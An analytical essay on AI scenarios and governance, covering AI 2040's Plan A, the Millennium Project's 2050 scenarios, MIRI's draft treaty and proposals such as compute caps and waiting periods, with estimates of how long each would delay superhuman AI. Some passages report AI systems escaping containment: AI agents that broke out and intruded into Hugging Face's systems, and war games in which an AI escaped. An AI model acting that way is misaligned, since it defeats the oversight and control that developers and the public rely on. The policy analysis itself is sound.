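Detail makes a scenario easier to check but less likely to come true as written. If a scenario has ten independent steps and each is 80% likely, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. Writing one can still be worthwhile, because spelling out every step exposes problems that are easy to miss in a general proposal. The AI Futures Project calls this "scenario scrutiny" and thinks most AI policy proposals would fail it.

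Kokotajlo and colleagues drafted *AI 2027* one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They later added a second ending, in which development slows down, because they wanted a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

Some branches in a scenario depend on technical facts rather than policy choices. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* has five scenarios based on two variables, the speed of AI progress and how concentrated its development is. Governments can influence both, but they cannot decide whether AI research is easy to automate. To learn what a policy would achieve, forecasters need scenarios that differ in that policy but share the same technical assumptions.

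### Three versions of 2050

The Millennium Project, a think tank with a worldwide network of futurists, wrote three scenarios about how AI and other technologies might change work by 2050. Its *Work/Technology 2050* (2019) describes the method. More than 300 specialists from over 45 countries suggested what the scenarios should cover, and over 450 people reviewed the drafts. They used Real-Time Delphi, an online questionnaire that lets participants see one another's answers and revise their own. National workshops then proposed responses, and five more panels rated 94 possible actions for effectiveness and feasibility.

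The project's local branches chose the experts, many of them futurists, so the panels are not a representative sample of any group. The repeated rounds probably removed some implausible details, but they did not produce a probability for any of the three scenarios.

The Millennium Project's *Future Work/Technology 2050 Global Scenarios* (2018) distinguishes narrow, general and super AI. People in the scenarios think of super AI as a new species. Each scenario has a world workforce of six billion in 2050.

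| Scenario | Employed | Self-employed | Informal economy | Unemployed or in transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It's Complicated | 2 billion | 2 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Political/Economic Turmoil | 1 billion | 1 billion | 2 billion | 2 billion |
| If Humans Were Free | 1 billion | 3 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion |

General AI arrives in the 2030s in all three. What governments do changes how people live with it, but hardly changes when it comes.

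The scenarios differ in whether governments guarantee people an income. In *If Humans Were Free*, the US Congress rejects a guaranteed income in 2025 but passes one in the early 2030s, once automation has lowered the cost of living. Governments pay for such schemes partly with taxes on robots, carbon and financial transfers. In *Political/Economic Turmoil*, leaders are too absorbed in short-term conflicts to have anything ready when jobs disappear. In *It's Complicated*, most countries cannot afford a basic income until the mid-2030s, and recessions force some to cut the payments.

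The scenarios also differ in how well people prepare for general AI. In the hopeful one, a movement to stop general AI research fails, but its pressure makes developers cooperate on safety, and the superintelligence that follows works with people. In the bleak one, there is little cooperation, developers install few off-switches, and some general AI systems set their own goals. By 2050, people suspect that a superintelligence is acting in ways they cannot understand. The UN Security Council in this scenario authorises action to end certain research in genetic modification, nanoweapons and particle physics, but it doesn't stop AI research.

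The three worlds differ in so many ways that a reader cannot tell how much any single decision matters. The hopeful scenario has a basic income, cooperation among AI developers, a successful campaign against organised crime and microbes that keep old people's minds sharp. Its closing comments attribute the outcome to technology, human development and economic policy together. That may be realistic, but a legislature that can adopt only one of these reforms would not learn which to choose.

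### What events have overtaken

Some of the scenarios' early dates have passed. *It's Complicated* has a devastating world recession in 2021, but the pandemic caused one in 2020 and the world economy grew strongly in 2021. In *Political/Economic Turmoil*, average unemployment worldwide passes 15–20% in the early 2020s, but it stayed well below 10%. One scenario describes India as the most populous country in 2050, which it became in 2023.

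The predicted route to general AI is also out of date. Like Kurzweil, the authors expected much from brain research, and also from systems such as IBM's Watson, but companies took a different approach. A date in the 2030s remains possible. Many researchers thought it early in 2018, but by late 2026 several prominent forecasts gave earlier dates.

The 2019 report also warns, citing a growing number of AI experts, that half the world could be unemployed by 2050 if political and economic systems stay the same and technology keeps accelerating. The project proposed 94 actions to change those systems, so low unemployment in 2050 would not show that the warning was mistaken.

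### Glenn on governing general AI

Jerome Glenn, who runs the Millennium Project, has since concentrated on the transition to general AI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, he argues that the initial conditions of general AI will determine whether superintelligence benefits humanity. He thinks that even if countries agree on those conditions, they will need a global system to enforce them.

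His new study had three phases. The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026) reports that the first phase collected the views of 55 AI leaders on 22 questions. In the second, 335 people from 65 countries assessed about 40 possible rules for general AI and five models of global governance. The third produced five scenarios, whose authors include Glenn and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, according to The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*.

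These scenarios end in 2035, about when general AI was just emerging in the 2018 versions. When it announced the report that August, The Millennium Project (2026) warned that people might face several AIs more capable than themselves within a few years. It quoted Stuart Russell, one of the 55 leaders and the author of a leading AI textbook, as saying it would be a "fatal mistake" to create general AI before solving the problems of governing it. On that view, the date of general AI should depend on policy, but no government in the three 2018 scenarios delays it.

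### How the deal in AI 2040 works

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which has superintelligence arriving in 2030 without intervention and in 2040 under its preferred Plan A, makes the date itself depend on policy. Its plans all start from the same technical position. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo from July 2026, explains the choice facing an American president in about 2029:

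| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D | Lets companies race |
| C | Regulates modestly, slowing down by no more than a few months so that China cannot overtake |
| B | Slows down in the same way and also tries to hold China back, perhaps by sabotage |
| A | Agrees with China on a slowdown that each side can verify |
| S | Agrees with other countries to shut frontier development down |

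The two governments do not trust each other, so Plan A has to work even if both try to cheat. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, sets out three steps:

1. The governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies design these chips and only a few factories make them.
2. They find the existing chips. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, and sales records lead to many of the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5% of them.
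3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's inspectors can check what the other is doing.

Each country then regulates its own companies under some shared principles. Nobody may let AI systems improve themselves at runaway speed, and companies must publish their AI research so that other companies and countries can catch up and no single group controls the only powerful AI. Each side must also be able to destroy the other's new computers if the deal collapses. For example, the United States might build its data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, where each could disable the other's without attacking its rival's homeland.

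### From 2029 to 2040

| Date | What happens under Plan A |
|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | AI improves but cannot yet do all the coding at AI companies. It becomes the main issue in the 2028 US election. |
| 2029 | The United States and China make the deal. They stop new training for about six months while they set up monitoring. |
| Early 2030s | Training resumes below a limit on capability that the two countries raise together. |
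| Mid- to late 2030s | Development pauses at roughly the level of the best human experts. |
| 2036–2037 | Only 8% of Americans have paid work. Others live on a dividend paid to every citizen. |
| 2040 | Superintelligence arrives after researchers solve alignment, the problem of making AI reliably want what its makers intend. |

Plan A's long pause falls between general and superhuman AI. Without a deal, both would exist by 2030. Under the plan, general AI arrives perhaps five years later than that and superintelligence ten years later. Plan A pauses at expert level on the view that people could still control such AI, even if it was not fully aligned, by keeping it inside secure data centres. Enormous numbers of these AIs would then work on alignment.

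Even during the slowdown, the world economy would nearly double every year, and governments would have to cap its growth at that rate. Alexander's reason for such limits is that if America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the American economy would become about nine times larger relative to China's within a decade, and America might then threaten China.

The 2040 in the title is not the expected date of superintelligence, even if governments adopt the plan. Alexander writes that superintelligence follows so soon after the alignment problem is solved "just for narrative flow". He would wait until 2100 if the AIs said they needed that long to be sure it was safe. Superintelligence could also come well before 2040 if the deal collapsed. A forecast conditional on Plan A would therefore span a very wide range of dates, and the group has published a story instead.

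Kokotajlo admits that the boundary between the plan's recommendations and its predictions is blurred. For example, the scenario gives foreigners a smaller dividend than Americans because the authors think governments would do that, although the authors themselves would prefer equal payments in the long run.

### Objections to Plan A

A secret project is the most obvious way to cheat. The AI Futures Project estimated with 80% confidence that a competent Chinese effort that started a year before the deal could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power. That assumes the United States also carries out its side competently. According to Alexander, the group calculated that a project with 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo adds that smuggling makes the problem worse, because the Chinese government may not know where all the chips in China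 are, in which case it could not prove its honesty even if it wanted to.

Better algorithms could shorten the decade. Suppose a company with 10% of the world's AI chips would need one year to get from automated research to superintelligence, and that doubling the computing power halves the time. A secret project with 1.5% of the chips would need nearly seven years, or only 20 months if everyone's algorithms became four times as efficient. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Plan A's requirement that companies publish their research matters, since a secret project could read it.

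Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, answers in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A* that algorithms spread to secret projects but chips do not. The scenario therefore lets legal projects gain computing power while it severely limits progress in algorithms. Alexander accepts that a deal would become impossible if university-grade computers were ever enough to train dangerous AI. He expects that to take decades, which is one reason the plan does not simply stop development and wait.

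One problem with Larsen's answer, raised in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, is that the growing stock of chips would be ready for use if the deal broke down. Kokotajlo estimates that the race could restart with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. How much this matters depends on what would have happened otherwise. For someone who thinks racing is 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster race adds little risk. But the stockpile could cause an intelligence explosion that a shortage of chips would have prevented.

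This is why Plan A lets each side destroy the other's new computers. The threat to do so has to be credible during a crisis, when leaders have the most reason to hesitate or strike too early. Larsen is interested in a version that restricts chips instead of algorithms. It would leave less computing power available for rapid AI development if the agreement failed, and it would be easier to enforce, but it would also reduce the legal projects' lead over a secret one.

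Political will is the weakest part of the plan. Alexander says that America is wise in this story by "narrative fiat", while other countries have to behave realistically. Larsen thinks governments probably won't adopt the plan, and the authors put the chance of something like it at 5–20%. Kokotajlo has since changed his estimate, according to Lawfare. Even if governments did adopt the plan, he would put the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%.

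A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post objected that the scenario has leaders in 2028 thinking about AI much as safety researchers do, in terms of a race with China, when politicians might treat AI and China as separate issues. The commenter also found it odd that no plan has the US government take over the AI companies, although voters who disliked the companies might support it. This is a serious gap because a nationalised project could either slow development or speed it up.

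Kokotajlo responds to doubts about political will by arguing that opinion can change very fast in a crisis. He gives the example of the United States and the Soviet Union, which became allies soon after Hitler invaded the Soviet Union. He also cites the Trump administration, which had opposed all sorts of AI regulation but then quickly ordered a stop to the deployment of Claude over fears that users could bypass its safeguards.

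The group's war games offer some support, though players often acted too late. In about 100 games, most of which began a few months before AI automated AI research, the United States and China quite often agreed to switch off their data centres, usually after an AI had escaped. About ten games began with both countries interested in Plan A, and these went better on average. In roughly two of them, governments restricted computing power without making research public, learned little about alignment, and then lost control of AI after a new administration removed the limits. The players were not real governments, and the organisers chose the starting points, so the games are more useful for finding ways to fail than for estimating how often each would happen.

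*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, argues that the plan describes how governments would watch and threaten each other but includes no procedures for making decisions. Kokotajlo holds that the only fixed agreement would be on transparency, and that countries would argue about everything else case by case. He compares this to the constant contact between the Allies during the Second World War. The comparison is weaker for a deal that must last ten years, because the wartime alliance lasted about four and was united by a common enemy.

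### A deal that may come too late

In the scenario, the deal comes about a year before AI would have automated coding. Larsen thinks the chances of stopping secret projects are good with that much time, and much worse once an intelligence explosion is well under way. By July, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, so even he thought it more likely than not that the 2029 deal would come too late. He said he now wished the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first, partly because a breakthrough might come during negotiations with China.

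In November the AI Futures Project went further and said that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody slowed down. If so, the scenario's 2029 deal would come about two years too late. Keeping the scenario's one-year margin would have required an agreement by the end of 2026, and none exists. Interpretations of the same evidence that predict a later arrival would still leave time for the deal, but a government could not count on them.

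An earlier deal would also have to rely on cruder verification. Kokotajlo estimates that a crash programme to build transparent data centres would take six to eighteen months. Until they were built, inspectors could visit existing data centres and confirm that the chips were cold and switched off. These inspections could start immediately, but everyone who relied on those data centres would lose their AI services. The plan's mechanism could therefore still work on a shorter timeline, but its unhurried schedule would have to change.

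### MIRI's four trajectories

Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), divide the possibilities differently in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. In Off Switch and Halt, the trajectory they prefer, countries build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development and then stop it. In US National Project, the American government races to build superintelligence under its own control. Light-Touch continues the present approach, with private companies in charge and few rules. In Threat of Sabotage, countries hold one another back by threatening to disrupt any project that gets too far ahead.

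Light-Touch resembles Plan D. Off Switch and Halt resembles Plan S, for which MIRI has since drafted a treaty. The national project is close to the government takeover that the reader of *AI 2040* missed. Threat of Sabotage could slow development without any agreement, a possibility forecasters miss if they ask only whether governments will sign a treaty.

### Should each branch have a probability?

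Climate researchers argued for years about whether outcomes can be forecast while policy is undecided, before AI researchers faced the same question. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions. They varied in population, economic growth and technology, but none included new policies to limit climate change. The IPCC called all of them equally sound and declined to assign them probabilities. Using these scenarios, it projected in 2001 that the world would warm by 1.4 to 5.8 °C between 1990 and 2100.

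The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that year that policymakers need to know whether 5.8 °C is a serious possibility or a remote one, which the range alone does not show. He argued that if experts refused to give probabilities, people who knew less would invent their own. He also showed that different reasonable ways of combining the scenarios with climate models gave quite different chances of severe warming.

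Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that probabilities in natural science rest on repeated experiments and measured frequencies. No one can rerun the twenty-first century to see how often societies choose coal. They feared that experts' guesses about such choices would look like scientific results and hide the uncertainty.

Suraje Dessai and Mike Hulme took up the dispute in 2004, in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?* They separated three kinds of uncertainty. Research can reduce the kind that comes from incomplete knowledge, and statistics can describe the kind that comes from natural randomness. The third kind arises because people respond to what they learn. They considered it beyond prediction, but they still saw plenty of room for probabilities that depend on stated assumptions about emissions. They also found that some planners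 need probabilities much more than others. For example, an engineer designing a sea wall for a given rise in sea level needs them more than a town that wants to be less vulnerable to any flood.

As Schneider had warned, people invented their own probabilities for a later set of scenarios. The highest, RCP8.5, dates from 2011 and implies nearly 5 °C of warming by 2100. Its designers meant it as a high-end case, but many researchers and journalists called it "business as usual", as if it were the most likely result of doing nothing. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that this label was misleading, because the scenario required coal use to grow fivefold by the end of the century. Defenders pointed out that total emissions up to then had closely matched the scenario. But the IPCC judged in 2021 that such high emissions had become unlikely, and modellers have since chosen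 a lower top scenario for their next round.

Falling prices for solar and wind power contributed to this change, as did climate policy, which also helped lower those prices. Alarming projections probably encouraged some of those policies. Nobody can say exactly how much of the scenario's failure came from poor assumptions about coal and how much came from people acting to prevent the outcome it described.

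### What carries over to AI

Readers of AI scenarios also supply probabilities when authors leave them out. If they treat the AI Futures Project's five plans as equally likely, they give a 40% chance to Plan A or Plan S, the two with an international agreement to hold AI back. If they treat MIRI's four trajectories likewise, they give a 25% chance to a halt. The two figures differ only because of the number of scenarios each group wrote. The AI Futures Project avoids part of this problem by publishing its 5–20% estimate.

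Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection also applies here. The 5–20% figure is a judgement about a few leaders in a situation that has never occurred. It comes from people who want the plan adopted and hope to change the number by publishing the scenario. Kokotajlo says that talking about an option may help to get it considered. This is a reason to ask outsiders for an estimate, as Macroscopic Ventures did with the Swift Centre forecasters, and to date and revise it, but it isn't a good reason to withhold the number, since readers will then rely on a worse one.

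Separating the policy from its effects is harder for AI than for the climate. Once climate researchers assume a path for emissions, they can use physics and more than a century of measurements to estimate the warming. AI forecasters who assume no slowdown still disagree by decades about when superhuman AI will arrive. They know even less about what would happen under a slowdown, because none has taken place. Forecasts for each branch would still help, but each should spread its probability over a wide range of years.

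Emissions grew more slowly than in RCP8.5, the highest climate scenario, but AI has repeatedly improved faster than most forecasters expected, so the decline of RCP8.5 is also no evidence that the fastest AI scenarios are exaggerated. The climate scenarios moved apart gradually, and people had about a decade to notice that RCP8.5 was becoming unlikely. The branches in *AI 2040* separate within a year or two of the president's decision, so a government that waited to see which branch it was on might no longer be able to switch to another.

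## The policy choices open in December 2026 and the delay each could bring

Scenarios can show how a policy might change the date of superhuman AI, but forecasters also need to know which policies governments and companies are considering and how much delay each would cause. So far, the only deliberate slowdowns have been those companies imposed on themselves. Where anyone has estimated the resulting delay, it is days or weeks. Longer delays would need laws or treaties that nobody has adopted.

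The length of the delay depends largely on who slows down. If only the leading developer does, the delay can't be much longer than its head start, because a rival will build the first superhuman system instead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They think an agreement between the United States and China would last perhaps a couple of years before somebody else caught up, unless the two enforced it worldwide.

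### What AI companies and their staff have proposed

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the first signatories included chief executives and chief scientists. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, notes that they wanted mechanisms for later use and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter therefore delays nothing by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that the signatories turned to the government because no company thought it could slow down alone.

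OpenAI briefly paused parts of its frontier development after its AI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

In September, Amodei (2026) cited that incident in *We Must Pace the Frontier* when he called for slower progress. He wanted companies to continue training but take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He thought that "even an extra year or two" before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

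*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside each company, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and powers to pace the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger new model to improve the next one. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

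Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, and may wait longer if its safety and security work is not ready, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks 14 days is hopelessly short. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 to 50 km/h in fog near the Grand Canyon. After the November essay, he wrote that he should have described slowing only to 85 km/h (Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

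On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed instead that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The delay could be negligible or very long, depending on where the limits lie and what counts as adequate. A waiting period is easier to forecast because its length does not depend on anyone's judgement of whether a model is safe.

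### How much a waiting period would buy

Two analyses have applied the AI Futures Project's model of AI research to Amodei's proposal. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the delay to a superhuman AI researcher and to TED-AI, the system that matches top experts at nearly everything. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence.

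| Waiting period | Superhuman AI researcher | TED-AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | – |

The delay grows with each milestone because the wait applies again to every new model. If a company needed six more generations of models to reach superintelligence, and all research stopped during each wait, six waits of 60 days would add about a year. Gould and Bostock estimate a delay of about a third of that, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

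These figures probably overstate the delay the policy would bring. Lifland assumed that the wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. Amodei's rule would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by improving its models in small steps. The 14-day figures also depend on the wait continuing throughout the period of fastest progress, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. If its rivals don't adopt the wait, one of them may build the first superhuman system. The two analyses agree well, but they use the same model, so neither independently confirms the other.

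Lifland thinks postponing the training run matters even less. He estimates that it would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects that is slightly too low. Amodei called the same six weeks "very substantial", but he and Lifland are measuring different things. Anthropic may lose a good part of its lead over OpenAI in six weeks, but its researchers keep working during the delay, so the run that starts in January will use better methods than one started in November would have.

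None of this comes close to the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September, as Gould and Bostock point out.

### Limits on computing for research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of its computing power that a company may spend on making AI more capable. Companies would publish how they use their chips, and independent auditors would check these reports. In the paper's example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping the share for capabilities research at 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year.

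A rough check gives a similar answer. Going from 64% to 15% cuts the computing for research by a factor of 4.3. If we assume the company's total computing triples every year, its research computing will return to the old level in about 16 months. The weakness of capping a percentage is that research can grow again as the company buys chips, and a company that serves more customers may have more money to buy them.

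Companies could also disguise capabilities research as something else. In supplements to the proposal, Dean and Larsen accept that their basic disclosure method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown. They think that with further measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. That error is tolerable under a 15% cap but would be a serious problem under a 5% cap.

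*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), a post by members of the AI Futures Project, finds that a compute cap slows research at once, while a waiting period does more in the long term. This makes sense, because a waiting period only matters to the extent that AI is doing the research. The post therefore favours using both.

A safety law does not necessarily delay AI, so its passage alone is not a reason to forecast a later date. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing among capabilities research, safety research and customers. If a regulator makes the company take the computing for extra safety work from customers, capabilities arrive on the same dates as they would have without the rule. In his main example, with most of the safety work done early, the chance of catastrophe still falls from 75%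 to 51%. Those percentages depend on his assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, which nobody has measured.

### Slower growth in computing

The estimates of delay so far come from members of the AI Futures Project, who want a slowdown, or from others who used the project's model. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, approached the question differently. They asked what would happen to METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete, if computing grew more slowly for any reason. Their argument has three steps:

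1. The time horizon depends on effective compute, so it grows with both training compute and better algorithms.
2. Algorithms improve through experiments, which need computing, and new ideas get harder to find. In the long run, algorithms therefore improve at a rate proportional to the growth in computing for experiments.
3. Between 2019 and 2025, both computing and the time horizon grew at steady rates. If the first two steps are right, growth in one must be proportional to growth in the other.

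The result is a simple formula, where *c* is a constant:

growth rate of time horizon = *c* × growth rate of research computing

If the growth rate of computing halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues checked the theory by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because the models in each family share algorithms. The time horizon rose with training compute roughly as the formula requires, though the gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models. They call this evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive.

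They then used OpenAI's plans for spending on computing, which slow down after about 2028. AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2029 on the old trend, but in 2033 with the slowdown. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins.

Slower growth causes a much longer delay than a single setback. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, started from a model that could handle 39-minute tasks and a doubling time of 218 days. At that rate, month-long tasks were eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. A policy that halved the time horizon once would delay them by 218 days, while one that halved the growth rate would delay them by 4.8 years.

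On this model, halving growth doubles the time remaining, so it would delay a milestone that is ten years away by ten years, but one that is a year away by only a year. Someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 should therefore expect a much shorter delay from a limit on computing growth than someone who expects one in 2040 would.

The dates in the 2025 forecast no longer hold, because time horizons have grown faster than it assumed. A bigger problem is that Whitfill and colleagues left labour out of the main model and assumed that computing is the bottleneck, which rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. That assumption was easier to defend before METR estimated that AI was considerably speeding up Anthropic's research.

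Their appendix sketches a version that includes labour. Suppose that training compute and algorithms contribute equally to progress, that computing and labour contribute equally to improving algorithms, and that both have been growing at the same rate. If growth in computing halves while labour grows as before, progress falls to about 63% of its old rate instead of 50%. If AI systems doing research then make labour grow three times as fast, progress is an eighth faster than it was before the limit. A limit on computing therefore slows progress much more if it takes effect before AI can do most of the research.

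### The position in Washington

President Trump's administration wants AI companies to keep building. On 29 September it hosted their leaders at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House is considering making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Even if it were binding, audits would delay AI only if somebody had the power to stop a company that failed one.

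Trump has also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with President Xi, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). However, Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

The same administration has already held up particular models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Such orders delay customers' access, but they delay superhuman AI only if they also interrupt research or cut the income that pays for it. A forecaster should therefore not assume that a few weeks without a product will delay the arrival of superhuman AI by the same amount.

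Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Congress has not passed it. If Congress did pass it and China continued its own development, Scher and colleagues' six-month estimate for an American pause would be a reasonable first guess at the delay. Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions are growing as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift.

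### California's bill

States can act without waiting for Congress. On 8 December, California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. It would impose both a cap on computing for research and a waiting period from 1 April 2027, but it does not yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the wait. It would also let a state agency limit the pace of AI in other ways from July. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, think the bill might bring a delay of "quite optimistically, a year or so". They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

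Their own objections suggest that the delay would be shorter:

- The bill exempts models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Algorithms improve so quickly that a new model below the line might outperform the older, larger one that a company would otherwise have to use during the wait.
- Start-ups could use the newest models for AI research without waiting, and the results might find their way back to the big companies.
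- Independent checks on how companies use their computing would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap.
- Kokotajlo's median date for a superhuman AI researcher is now May 2027, a month after the bill would take effect.

Federal law could also override the bill. Congress has argued over whether to stop states from regulating AI. Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees for frontier AI. A weak federal law that overrode California's could bring superhuman AI sooner, even though it would look like new regulation.

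### China and the United Nations

China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up its AI legislation and set safety standards for AI systems from development to use. As long as American companies lead, a Chinese slowdown would do little to delay the first superhuman system. It would mainly let the United States slow down for longer without losing its lead.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on 23 November for countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year. That is fast for the UN, but the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so one might already exist by then. Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate", but the call sets no deadlines or common limits, and neither the United States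 nor China signed it. Neither initiative delays AI development yet, though either could help start negotiations on something stronger.

### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues at MIRI have written the most restrictive of the detailed proposals. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors those above 10²². In 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B had already used four or five times the upper limit in training. The coalition would find existing chips and track new ones. In the proposal's 2026 conference version, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

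A long delay is conceivable because the treaty would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms became about 3.5 times as efficient each year. If that pace continued under the treaty, in under four years a legal training run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as good as one that takes 10²⁶ today. If AI made algorithms improve two or three times as fast, this would take 15 to 22 months.

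Scher and colleagues say the treaty could bring a delay of "potentially decades". They think it was technically feasible in 2025, when they wrote, but that the political will to adopt it did not exist. Their estimate describes how long the treaty is meant to last, and nobody has tested whether governments could police research on algorithms for that long. Such research is much harder to detect than a building full of chips.

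### US export controls and China's lag

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. How much this has achieved looks very different depending on which of the usual measures of China's position is used. Scher and colleagues put the nearest Chinese company about six months behind. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a report for the research group Forethought, says that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. If computing power triples every year in both countries, a ninefold lead equals two years of growth.

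Chinese companies can be two years behind in chips but only six months behind in models because they learn from American companies. They read published research and "distil" American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. They may also steal algorithms. So how far the controls have set China back depends on whether one measures the lag in chips or in models.

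Neither gap measures the effect of the controls alone. That would require knowing how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls, how many they have smuggled in, and how much the controls encouraged China to build its own. Two analysts could agree on every measurement and still disagree about the size of the setback, because they make different assumptions about what would have happened without the controls.

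The controls do not directly delay the first superhuman system, since American companies are ahead. But a bigger lead would allow a longer American slowdown. Parrack argues that the lead makes pacing feasible, and that computing power will matter more as AI does more of the research. He also considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies keep theirs separate. If five companies shared the American total equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much computing power as a single Chinese project.

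*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and fewer advances to steal. If so, an American pause would bring a longer delay than the estimated six months. The delay would be shorter than six months if Chinese companies stopped relying on American work or if the controls failed.

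### Choices that speed AI up

Governments can also bring the date forward, and the American government is trying to. Trump backed more data centres on the day he announced the accord, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. Subsidies and quicker permits for power stations would have a similar effect. Large military orders would give companies more money for chips and make governments less willing to restrict them.

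The formula from Whitfill and colleagues also applies to faster growth in computing. If a milestone is 28 months away and computing starts to grow a quarter faster, the milestone arrives in a little over 22 months. New data centres take time to build, so a subsidy adopted now could hardly affect a forecast of superhuman AI in 2027, but it could greatly affect a forecast for the 2030s.

Looser export rules would allow more chip sales to China, which would speed up Chinese developers and, if chips are scarce, might slow American ones. This could either hasten or delay the first superhuman system, but if the United States later slowed down, China would catch up sooner. Amodei instead backs three bills that would tighten control over chips.

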